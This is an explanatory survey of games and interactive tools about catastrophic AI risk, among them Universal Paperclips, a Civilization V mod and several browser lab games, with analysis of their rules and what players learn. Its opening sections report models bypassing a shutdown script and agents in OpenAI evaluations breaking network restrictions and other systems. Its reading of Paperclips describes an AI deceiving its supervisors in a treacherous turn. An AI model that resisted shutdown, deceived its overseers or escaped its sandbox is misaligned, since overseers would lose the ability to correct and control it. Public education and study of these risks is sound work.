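# Games and interactive tools that explain catastrophic AI risk to the public

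## What the tools are and what it means for one to work

Games and interactive tools about catastrophic AI risk show the public how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a disaster. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or more, and it includes existential risk, the chance that humanity is ended or permanently disempowered. The tools include browser games, modifications of commercial games, board games, role-play exercises, web pages and chatbots. Many are serious games, which teach, persuade or train as well as entertain. Hobbyists, academics and campaigners have been making these tools since 2017, and most present a version of the same argument about how people could lose control of capable AI systems.

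### The argument behind the tools

Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with goals that nobody intended. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A failure of alignment is mostly an annoyance in a weak system, but it might be impossible to correct in a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this outcome loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they could do harm.

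A system can become dangerous without a hostile goal. Suppose its task is to prove theorems. It will prove more of them with more computers, and none once someone switches it off. The same is true if the task is curing diseases or making paperclips, so systems with very different goals could all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument about shutdown: staying in operation would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to try to stay in operation, and therefore to avoid shutdown.

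Thorstad objects that the second step does not follow from the first. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on may serve one goal while damaging another. Anyone arguing for an existential risk also has to show that systems would resist shutdown in situations where staying on leads to catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals a system might have. The argument therefore depends on further premises about what the goals are and how much weight each carries. A game that gives its AI a single goal and a single score builds those premises into its rules, and a player may never notice them.

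Experiments on shutdown give the argument some support, though less than headlines suggest. In one that Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. The task was harmless, and Thorstad suggests that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

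More recent evidence comes from outside such staged tests. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the relevant behaviours as crude, largely confined to laboratories and usually easy to detect. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), between May and July agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident ended without a catastrophe, but an international scientific panel concluded in September that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

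The usual explanation for why anyone would release a system they could not trust is race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to cut safety work so as not to fall behind. Imagine two companies that would each need six months to test a new model properly. Both would be better off if both tested, but if only one does, it loses six months of customers and investment. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever it expects the other to do. The argument weakens if a law binds both companies, or if customers punish unsafe products. Companies have also begun to write limits for their own models. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Microsoft AI published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that Anthropic already had a similar rule.

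According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they stop exercising control. Most of the games are about the active kind, which provides an opponent and an ending.

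### What the user does

The tools differ most in the role they give the user. In some games, the player is the AI. The best known of these, Universal Paperclips, is an incremental game, in which the player makes numbers grow by clicking and buying upgrades. By playing as the AI, a player can discover why a system with a dull goal would try to acquire more resources.

In a second group, the player runs a laboratory or a country and decides how fast to develop AI. In *AI Lab*, a browser game whose first phase takes about twenty minutes, the player has to buy computing power, train models and deal with "alignment decay" before revenue collapses. Its maker wants players to feel the incentive to cut corners. In monocular's *Project Basilisk*, a text-heavy browser game that lasts a few hours, the player hires researchers and races to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),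 meaning AI at roughly human level across most tasks.

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people act as governments, companies or AI systems and decide what to do in a scenario. A facilitator runs it and decides the consequences of their actions, and players then compare the game with the real world in a debrief. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the leading example, Intelligence Rising. These exercises date quickly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) noted that AI was changing faster than the game's makers could follow. A facilitator can at least update the scenario between sessions, while someone playing an old browser game has no way to update it.

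Interactive explainers are web pages that teach by letting the reader choose, adjust or predict something. They range from a quiz with jokes to a scenario with branching endings. The newest tools are chatbots, language models that answer questions about AI risk or argue that the risk is real. A chatbot can respond to a user's own objections, which a game with a fixed script can't do. But every user gets a different lesson, so nobody can check all of them for accuracy in advance.

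### From 2017 to 2026

Universal Paperclips came out in 2017. In 2018, researchers in Cambridge released a modification of the strategy game Civilization V that adds superintelligence. *Games (posts describing)*, an index on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, lists two posts by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One, from about 2020, is on The AI Safety Game, and the other, from about 2022, is on The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game about an AI takeover. Kokotajlo later co-authored AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that has its own tabletop exercise. The browser game The Choice Before Us appeared in December 2025, and the developer of another game, Project Basilisk, was still adding to it in 2026.

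Prize money encouraged some of the later work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, had earlier offered up to $100,000 for hopeful visions in its *Worldbuilding competition*. Its 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, instead asked for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The institute's newsletter *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024) named the general public as the primary audience. The contest drew more than 180 entries, and nine judges divided $70,000 among six winners. *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, won $20,000, and two videos, a poster series, a multimedia story and a graphic novel won $10,000 each.

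No game won money, but two received honourable mentions: Ctrl+Cmd, a management game about a technology company, and This Is Not A Game, a retro-style quiz. The judges' comments show why it can be awkward to convey a message through a game. Beatrice Erkers thought Ctrl+Cmd was well made but time-consuming, and poorly suited to people who do not usually play games. Ben Cumming liked the quiz but wanted it to explain more after a correct answer.

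Games did much better a year later. The 2025 contest took its name from Keep The Future Human, an essay by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises his view. The institute offered more than $100,000 and suggested, among other formats, a "tycoon-style" video game about how society handles superintelligence. It received over 300 entries. As the institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports, three of the five grand prizes went to playable work:

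- The AI After Tomorrow, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a print-at-home board game in which two players cooperate to find four solutions before six disasters occur.
- The Alignment Game, by Radina Kraeva, makes the user an AI policy chief who takes seven decisions, on matters such as computing limits and liability, and arrives at one of six futures.
- The Choice Before Us, by Nick Shapiro, puts the player in charge of an AI start-up.

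The other two went to an animated walkthrough and a short story.

### What "working" can mean

In *A browser game about AI safety*, Nick Shapiro hoped players would share his game with friends and relatives who had never understood why alignment matters. "Sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't," he wrote. A game can get through to a player in several ways, and a survey needs a different question for each. Dana, an invented player, is a nurse who spends twenty minutes running an imaginary AI laboratory and loses twice before she wins.

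| Outcome | Question to Dana | Before play | After play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why might an AI system resist shutdown? | "It would want to live" | "It can't finish its task if it's off" |
| Probability | How likely is an AI catastrophe this century? | 5% | 5% |
| Worry | How worried are you, from 0 to 10? | 3 | 6 |
| Priority | Where does AI risk rank among ten national problems? | Ninth | Ninth |
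| Policy support | Should the law require safety tests before release? | Unsure | Yes |
| Action | Have you contacted a politician or joined a group? | No | No |

Dana now understands the argument, and losing the game twice has unsettled her. Her estimate of the probability of catastrophe has not changed, because she assumes that real companies watch their systems more closely than she watched hers. AI risk still ranks ninth among her concerns because she sees staff shortages on her ward every day. She favours a testing law, which takes no effort, but has not written to a politician, which would take an evening. The game's developer could accurately report success on half of these outcomes, and a sceptic could accurately report failure on the other half.

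The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. If the game's rival punished every delay, Dana might become more worried but less supportive of safety tests, because she had decided that her own country should hurry. Better understanding can even reduce concern, since someone who learns that the argument depends on extra premises about a system's goals may find it less convincing. An answer given a minute after losing a game may also change within a month.

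### Kinds of evidence

Reading a game's rules reveals its procedural rhetoric, the claims it makes through the system in which players act. Watching people play, or collecting comments from players and facilitators afterwards, shows which of those claims players notice and which they misread. User counts measure reach, and ratings measure enjoyment. A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions twice but has no comparison group, so researchers may mistake the effect of a news story that breaks in between for an effect of the game. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment.

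Two biases affect much of this evidence. The first is self-selection, in which people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. Project Basilisk has an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, but only ten people rated it, and people who seek out a game of several hours about AGI were probably already interested in the subject. The second is the demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher or host hopes to hear. If a facilitator asks participants whether AI is dangerous after they have spent an afternoon role-playing an AI disaster, they can easily tell which answer would please. Random assignment addresses self-selection between the groups in an experiment, but participants can still guess the experiment's purpose, and the results cannot show whether people outside the study would choose to open the game.

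### Informing and persuading

A tool informs people when it makes their beliefs more accurate, and persuades them when it moves their opinions towards its maker's. A tool can persuade without informing. Justin Liang, another judge in the 2024 contest, enjoyed Ctrl+Cmd but found that nearly every technological advance in it seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity, and he came away confused about how risks lead to harms. A player who believed that scoring might finish more worried about AI but wrongly think that nearly every technological advance leaves humanity worse off.

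The contests rewarded persuasion more consistently than accuracy. In its 2024 brief, the institute told entrants that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if it builds agents more capable than people in every way. Many experts reject that claim. The institute also listed arguments against the risk and invited entrants to address them. The judges gave most weight to how effectively an entry conveyed the danger. Scientific accuracy was a separate criterion, partly because, the institute said, an unrealistic entry would be unlikely to motivate its audience. In 2025, accuracy was no longer a separate criterion. Aguirre and his colleagues scored entries on craft, accessibility, engagement with his essay, and how well they served the contest's aims, which included motivating action.

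Neither contest required entrants to test their work on the public, so a prize shows what the judges admired but is little evidence of what players learn. A fair test of whether a tool informs people would include questions whose correct answers make the danger look smaller, as well as questions whose correct answers make it look larger. For instance, testers could ask whether experts agree that catastrophe is likely, or how most models in the shutdown experiment behaved once they had clear instructions. A tool that raised users' concern but made them worse at answering these questions would have persuaded them while misinforming them.

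## Games in which the player is the AI

A critic can study a game's rules to work out what a player who understood them perfectly would learn, even before anyone surveys players. The method comes from the game designer Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, or arguing through rules. For example, if every tax rise in a city-building game drives residents away, a player who wants a large city will learn to keep taxes low, even if the text never mentions economics. The critic works out what a rule rewards and what a player who wanted to win would do, then asks whether the real world works the same way.

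Bogost's own experience shows the limits of the method. In 2010 he released Cow Clicker, a Facebook game in which the player clicks a cow, waits six hours and clicks it again. He meant it as a satire of games that prey on compulsive behaviour. Schmalzer (2019) reports in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that it drew over 50,000 players in a few months, many of whom missed the joke and played for enjoyment. When another designer, Frank Lantz, saw ways to make it more fun, Bogost replied that Lantz was missing the point, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*.

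In October 2017, Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released Universal Paperclips, a free browser game in which the player is a superintelligence that makes paperclips. He said in Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018) that he wanted to design an incremental game and only then thought of a theme. The theme came from a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom published in 2003, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

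### Selling paperclips and earning trust

Frank Lantz's Universal Paperclips opens with a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click uses an inch of wire and adds one clip to the total. The player sets a price, sells the clips, and spends the money on wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically. The game gives no reason for making so many paperclips, but players soon want the number to rise. Lantz uses this feeling to convey the idea that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal well even if the goal isn't sensible. He told Y Combinator that the player is intelligent and is still "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal".

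The comparison between the player and Bostrom's AI has a weakness, because the player makes paperclips for amusement and will stop when the game becomes boring. The AI makes paperclips for their own sake, so it would never have a reason to stop.

After 2,000 clips, the AI's human supervisors start to trust it. The player spends points of trust on processors, which generate "operations", and on memory, which limits how many operations the AI can store. The player uses operations for research. The AI starts with two points of trust and gets one more at 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips. Each milestone is the sum of the previous two, so every point takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last. Earning 100 points this way would take more than 500 sextillion (5 × 10²³) clips.

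The AI can earn trust much faster by doing people favours. The player-maintained Universal Paperclips Wiki lists the price and reward of the four largest favours. Yomi is a currency the AI earns by running strategy tournaments.

| Favour | Cost | Trust earned |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for male pattern baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| Solution to global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |
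| World peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| Cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |

In the game, the baldness cure takes fewer resources than the cancer cure and earns twice as much trust. The joke illustrates a serious claim that an AI seeking people's approval will do what pleases them most, which may not be what helps them most. Developers who train systems on human feedback face the same problem.

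The player must complete a project called Coherent Extrapolated Volition before any of the four favours becomes available. The name comes from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In the game, completing the project earns one point of trust, and the AI uses its new understanding of what people value to get more processors.

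The favours earn 57 points of trust in total. A player who is still short of 100 can give the supervisors money, starting at $500,000 and doubling each time. The AI also needs 70,000 operations to design the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as flying "brand ambassadors". Releasing them uses 100 trust. The screen then flashes and displays a message that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips, and trust disappears from the game.

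Lantz planned this betrayal from the beginning. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he said that the cures and world peace were always a means to an end, and that the player would abandon them as soon as possible. The rule illustrates how an AI can cooperate only as a means to an end. An AI that wanted its supervisors' processors would cure cancer, and so would an AI that cared about people, so the supervisors cannot tell the two apart by watching what they do. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn", and the tabletop role-playing game *The Treacherous Turn* takes its name from his phrase.

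### Converting the Earth and then the universe

The second stage replaces the market with an industrial system. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power them all. The player buys this equipment with clips, so spending nearly all of them now yields the most clips later. This stage illustrates that resources are useful for any goal. If "hospital bed" replaced "paperclip" throughout the game, the rules would stay the same, and the Earth and its people would still end up as raw material.

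Leaving Earth requires 5 octillion clips, 120,000 operations and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy. In the third stage, the player launches probes that copy themselves and divides a limited number of points among abilities such as speed, exploration, self-replication and protection from hazards. A player who puts too many points into replication and too few into protection can lose probes faster than they multiply.

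The probes also give players a feel for exponential growth, which is slow and then sudden. A writer who covered the game for Vice followed a friend's progress by text message. The share of the universe explored stayed at zero to twelve decimal places for a long time, then climbed to 20% within hours. For example, if probes that have explored a billionth of one percent of the universe double that share every ten minutes, they take about five hours to reach 1% and little more than another hour to reach 100%.

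In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Lantz says that people have no natural intuition for exponential growth, and that a good incremental game lets them feel it. His wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the growth curves for the game, so a player can learn from them what exponential growth is like, but not whether real AI systems would grow that way. Even in the game, growth is uneven. Vice's essayist describes shortages, plateaus and poor upgrade choices that leave the player waiting for days.

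Some of the probes stop caring about paperclips. The game calls this value drift, and once a million probes have drifted, they go to war with the rest. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces one playthrough in which the player had launched 2,385 probes. These had produced 77.6 octillion descendants, nearly 8% of which had drifted. The AI that deceived its supervisors cannot rely on its own copies, so the game presents alignment as a problem for anyone who creates capable agents, including an AI.

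When no matter remains, the leader of the drifters offers the AI exile in another universe. The player can accept and start again with a small bonus, or refuse and destroy the remaining drifters. After refusing, the player dismantles the AI's probes, drones, factories, processors and finally memory. The player then makes the last clips by clicking the original button, which brings the total to 30 septendecillion, a three followed by 55 zeros.

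This ending shows that the AI preserved itself only as a means of making paperclips. It has spent hours protecting and enlarging itself, but it turns itself into paperclips once that adds to the total. Thorstad's point that staying switched on can damage a goal applies to this AI only at the end, after it has consumed everything else. A system with several goals might face that conflict much earlier.

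### What the rules leave out

In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the AI's goal. Lantz's game starts after the AI has been given its goal, so players never see how the mistake happened or how the programmers could have avoided it. They also learn nothing about training, including how a system might acquire such a goal, which is one of the main things a sceptic would want to know. The 2022 short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* tries to fill this gap by drawing on research into how neural networks learn. It describes a takeover by Clippy, named after Microsoft's old paperclip-shaped office assistant.

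Nobody in Lantz's Universal Paperclips tries to correct the AI either, so the player never has to resist a change to its goal, as Bostrom's superintelligence would. The AI's supervisors have no off switch, and it loses trust only by spending it. It can't go bankrupt, because if it runs out of wire and money, the supervisors buy more wire in exchange for a point of trust. Dana, the invented nurse, could finish the game and still be unable to explain why an AI system might resist shutdown. A tabletop game such as The Treacherous Turn has an advantage here, because the person running it can let the human characters become suspicious and respond.

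For most of the game there is only one AI. Its competitors are ordinary companies, and the player buys control of the largest for $1 million. The supervisors seem merely gullible, trusting a dangerous system because it keeps making money and curing diseases. Because there is no rival AI laboratory, the game does not show how a race could lead people to release a system they already distrust.

Humanity then disappears at the press of a button. Schmalzer points out that the screen displays only what matters to paperclip production, so players lose sight of people as soon as the AI has no use for them. Vice's essayist wonders what a world that buys so many paperclips would look like, but players never see it. This conveys the AI's indifference very well. But the game skips the step that sceptics are most likely to dispute, which is how a program that sells paperclips could overpower billions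 of people. The AI does it with HypnoDrones, and Lantz never explains how they work.

Players also have to carry out the takeover to advance. An essay in Vice mentions players who decline to go that far, but the game has no more stages for them. Everyone else releases the drones at least partly to find out what happens next. Their choice is good evidence of human curiosity and of Lantz's skill, but it can't show that an AI system would do the same.

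### The dispute over paperclips

The game centres on what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse*, a shorter review, praises the game as a fitting use of the genre and explains that a harmless-sounding goal can threaten people because their bodies are made of matter that could be made into paperclips.

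The absurdity of the paperclip goal helps to isolate the idea that a mind could be brilliant and still want something worthless. If an AI destroyed the world while trying to cure disease, a player might blame the programmers' arrogance or decide that "disease" is hard to define. It is harder to find a sympathetic reason for making 30 septendecillion paperclips, and stupidity doesn't explain it either, since the same AI cured cancer and ended all wars. A goal this silly is also easy to remember and repeat.

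A silly goal, however, gives sceptical players an easy reason to dismiss the danger. No company would tell a superintelligence to make unlimited paperclips, so the danger seems to depend on a foolish instruction that a more careful one would fix. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes the game as enjoyable but its scenario as remote. It argues that an AI capable of such elaborate planning could probably interpret what its creators intended.

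In reply to this, the game presents an AI that interprets people's intentions so well that it knows they will pay more for hair than for a cure for cancer, but ignores those intentions once it can. An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. This reply is limited, because developers may be able to train a system to act on its understanding of what they want. Orthogonality makes a brilliant paperclip maker possible, but does not determine how likely training is to produce one.

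People who worry about AI have made similar complaints about the original arguments. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher, wants the field of AI safety to keep growing but thinks the classic arguments, which Bostrom developed most fully in *Superintelligence*, have had too little scrutiny for the money and careers that now depend on them.

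The paperclip story is therefore a good answer to the mistaken belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise or kind, but it is a poor forecast. To persuade sceptics that the danger is likely, a designer would need to choose a goal that a real company might accidentally train into a system, and show how that could happen.

### What Lantz intended and what players noticed

Lantz did not intend the game as a forecast or a warning to civilisation. In Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips*, he compared it to a piece of music, called himself an optimist, and said that many people misread Bostrom as saying a disaster is likely, when his point is that it is possible. He told PCGamesInsider.biz that the game was "playable philosophy" and that he would love it to contribute to the discussion of AI.

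Lantz hoped players would become absorbed in the paperclips, then step back and wonder what else in their lives was like that. When Y Combinator's interviewer asked whether the average player took such lessons away, he was unsure, saying, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening."

Critics drew different lessons from *Universal Paperclips*. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* presented the game as an explanation of why AI could endanger humanity. Rhizome's reviewer saw a horror story about accumulation, and Vice's essayist was reminded of markets, governments and media companies that pursue the wrong targets. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* describes gaining more respect for incremental games, which its writer had looked down on.

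Critics disagree about whether a player learns what it is like to be an AI. 50 Years of Text Games quotes Yudkowsky, who thought the game excelled at making people understand something "very, very, very not human". Schmalzer, who is more cautious, compares players to slot-machine gamblers, who describe a trance in which they seem to merge with the machine. He thinks the game gives players some sense of following arbitrary rules without question. But players follow those rules through buttons and figures designed for human eyes, which a computer would not need, so the machine remains alien to them. On his reading, players learn at least as much about their own habits with computers as about AI.

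These writers all cover games or technology and were looking for a meaning, but even they can miss what a rule is meant to convey. PCGamesInsider.biz's writer described the ending accurately and discussed the game's themes with Lantz, but mistook the enemies in space for other galactic races. The enemies are the AI's own probes, which no longer have the goal of making paperclips.

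## Games in which the player runs a laboratory or a country

Management games put the player in charge of building AI, as the head of a company or country that profits from better AI and has to decide how much of that profit to give up for safety. Rivals face the same decision at the same time, so these games can represent race dynamics. Lantz's Universal Paperclips leaves them out, and its players never meet the people who decided to build the AI.

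### A shared counter in Civilization V

In Civilization V, a commercial strategy game, each player leads a people from the ancient world to the near future by founding cities, trading, fighting and researching technologies. In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released Superintelligence, a free modification of the game. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, managed the project, and the developer Shai Shapira built it, according to the centre's announcement.

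One way to win the original game is to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The modification replaces this with a race to accumulate AI research points. Players earn points from research centres in their cities, and can speed up the research by building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The first civilisation to collect enough points creates a superintelligence and wins.

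The AI research also raises a risk counter. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, every research centre on the map adds to the counter, whoever owns it. At 800, a superintelligence escapes control and every civilisation loses. A late technology, militarised AI, strengthens a player's army but adds a lot to the counter.

Players can slow the counter by building safety centres. They can also pay city states, which are small neutral powers, to build their own, according to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod about superintelligent*. The abstract of a talk by Avin, in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, also mentions negotiating AI treaties with other civilisations.

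Avin told The Verge that investing in AI safety is "in some sense altruistic" and that his team tried to reproduce this in the rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five civilisations have two research centres each, and each centre adds one point to the counter every turn. The counter reaches 800 in 80 turns. If one civilisation builds two safety centres that each cancel a point per turn, the counter takes 100 turns to reach 800. All five civilisations get the extra 20 turns, but only the builder gives up resources it could have used to win the race, so each would prefer another to build the safety centres.

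While playing, Avin noticed that a civilisation between two aggressive neighbours could hardly manage AI risk, because the wars consumed its resources. He compared this with the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate on climate change. The observation is plausible, but it results from the game's rules, which make armies and laboratories compete for the same resources. It suggests something to look for in real conflicts but cannot show how real governments would behave.

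The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer felt none of this pressure. He played on the ordinary difficulty setting, which he finds a little too easy, and was soon so far ahead that militarised AI did not tempt him. He waited until he could build safety centres. He thought that deciding whether to accept a greater chance of catastrophe for an advantage would have been interesting in a close game. Players with a narrow lead can therefore learn from these rules that safety is a sacrifice, while those far ahead can learn that they can wait for it without losing their advantage.

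Many players may never have reached the choice, because the new rules affect only the last part of a very long game. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* reported that the creators therefore suggested starting in the modern era.

### Start-ups in the browser

Later designers avoided the long wait by making the whole game about AI. In The Choice Before Us, one of the 2025 prizewinners, the player starts with a small laboratory, and a rival appears as it grows. The rival steals the laboratory's resources if the player builds too slowly, but everyone loses if the player builds too fast without alignment. Its maker, Nick Shapiro, describes the challenge as "threading the needle".

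Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a proposed AI safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and have to shut down. But the pressure continues, because by then the world has begun to depend on the medicines, materials and climate technology that the player's AI makes possible.

The player wins by building what Shapiro calls Tool AI, systems of limited scope that help people instead of replacing them. He thinks the game is optimistic overall, but he wanted it to feel as unforgiving as reality, in which nobody wins merely for being one of the good guys. He says the game is not a simulation and that he made compromises to keep it fun.

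The other browser games are simpler:

- *AI Lab*, which its maker announced in April 2026, has so far only its first phase. It teaches some basic machine learning, such as the problem of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Rival laboratories are due to arrive in the second phase.
- *AI CEO* makes the player the head of a company from 2025 to 2045. The opening screen shows a market value of $1 billion and an "X-Risk" of 5%, alongside figures for the power of the company's model and its standing with regulators.
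- SirloinFarm's *Singularity Inc* is a card game that takes a few minutes. The player chooses one card per turn, manages computing power and tries to complete a safe superintelligence while competing with rival laboratories that behave in different ways.

Most of these games punish both haste and delay.

| Game | If the player goes too fast | If the player goes too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Every civilisation loses | Another civilisation can win first |
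| The Choice Before Us | Everyone loses | The rival steals resources |
| *AI Lab* | Revenue collapses | Rivals overtake the laboratory |
| Singularity Inc | AI escapes control worldwide | Rival laboratories can get ahead |

These games share a simple model in which AI development brings rewards and danger, safety work reduces the danger but takes time or money, and delay lets rivals get ahead. A good player looks for a pace fast enough to keep up with rivals but slow enough to avoid catastrophe.

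The model includes a speed at which a laboratory in a race is fast enough to compete and slow enough to be safe. Designers have a practical reason to include one, since few people enjoy a game they cannot win. But whether such a speed exists in reality is one of the main things people disagree about. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would remove the penalty for haste, while someone who thinks no current method could control a superintelligence would remove the safe path.

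The model also assumes, as a rule of the game, that misaligned AI ends the world. Players can learn why competing companies might take too many risks, but not why the AI would be dangerous, so a player who already doubted the danger has no new reason to believe in it.

### Who pays for a mistake

In the Civilization modification and *The Choice Before Us*, one player's carelessness can ruin everyone, but in *AI Lab*, building too fast reduces the laboratory's own revenue. These designs lead to different conclusions about whether companies need outside rules.

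Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $10 million and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The average cost of skipping the test is $20 million, twice the saving. A company that had to pay for all the damage would run the test. If other people bore 90% of the damage, the company's average cost would be $2 million, so it would come out ahead on average by skipping the test.

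A player whose revenue collapses after every careless decision may conclude that companies already have enough reason to be careful. This is partly true of products that fail in front of customers, but less true of a catastrophe, in which the company would lose its business and everyone else would lose far more. The shared counter represents that gap better, but overstates it by leaving out small accidents that hurt only the careless company, which in reality could serve as a warning before a larger one.

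### What a visible limit hides

The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer's main complaint is that the modification shows players the exact point at which AI will take over. He argues that much of the real danger comes from not knowing when a takeover will become possible.

In a hypothetical one-player version, the player controls the counter and can stop it at any level. The payoff equals the level reached, because more AI brings more benefits, but a catastrophe reduces the payoff to zero. If the player knows that the limit is 800, the best plan is to stop at 799, which earns 799 points with no risk.

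Now suppose the player knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 400 to 1,200. The average limit is still 800, but stopping at 799 now leads to catastrophe about half the time, because about half of the possible limits are lower.

A player who has safely reached level *x* can take one more step, which adds one point if nothing goes wrong. The step has a 1 in (1,200 − *x*) chance of causing a catastrophe, in which the player would lose all *x* points. The step is worth taking while *x* is less than 1,200 − *x*, so the best stopping point is 600.

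| Stopping point | Chance of catastrophe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 400 |
| 600 | 25% | 450 |
| 799 | 50% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 250 |

Someone who learned from the visible counter to stop at 799 would destroy the world half the time and do no better on average than someone who stopped at 400. The reviewer's objection is therefore strong, since a visible limit makes avoiding catastrophe a matter of careful budgeting.

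A known limit also makes cooperation look too easy. When everyone can see that the counter stands at 799, no civilisation gains by adding another point, because that would destroy its own cities too. With a hidden limit, a civilisation at 600 faces only one chance in 600 that the next step is fatal. If it is losing a war, it may well take that chance, and so may its enemy, so the danger grows through steps that each look reasonable to the side taking them.

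Hiding the limit would still not teach players the right amount of caution. The best strategy in the example accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe because a catastrophe scores zero, the same as never having played. If a catastrophe scored minus 200 points instead, the best stopping point would fall to 500. If it scored minus 400, the player should never go beyond 400. A player who loses a computer game loses a few hours, so gambling on reaching 600 may be sensible in the game but teach a bad habit for situations where more is at stake.

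The reviewer admits that a game as long as Civilization would not be much fun if it could end without warning. He would have settled for some acknowledgement that the counter is unrealistic. A designer could also show players a range of possible limits, or hide the limit in a short game like Singularity Inc, where players would lose a few minutes to a surprise ending instead of a whole weekend.

A percentage can be as misleading as a counter. The opening screen of *AI CEO* shows an "X-Risk" of 5%, which could mean that the company is a twentieth of the way to disaster, that there is a 5% chance of disaster by 2045, or that there is a 5% chance every year. A 5% chance every year would add up to a 64% chance over the game's 20 years. A player who took the figure for an expert estimate might not know which of these claims to believe.

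Shapiro wanted misaligned AI to feel real and unsettling, so the buttons and displays in The Choice Before Us may start to misbehave as the game's AI becomes more powerful. This conveys danger without relying on a number, and is probably more memorable than a rising bar. But it suggests that misalignment will be visible early, while the paperclip maker in Lantz's game behaves perfectly until it no longer needs its supervisors.

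### Safety as a purchase

The Civilization modification makes safety look like something a player can buy, since paying for a safety centre slows the counter. Avin advises players who choose to develop AI to have more safe AI research than rogue AI research, as though the two were measured in the same units and one could cancel the other. The genre encourages this, because players of management games spend most of their time dividing up scarce resources, and whatever a designer wants them to care about tends to become another resource.

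The rule is realistic because safety work needs money, skilled people and computers that a company could use for something else. The order of discoveries also seems sensible to the Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer. Players learn how to do AI research long before they learn how to make it safe, and many people who work on AI safety fear the same will happen in reality.

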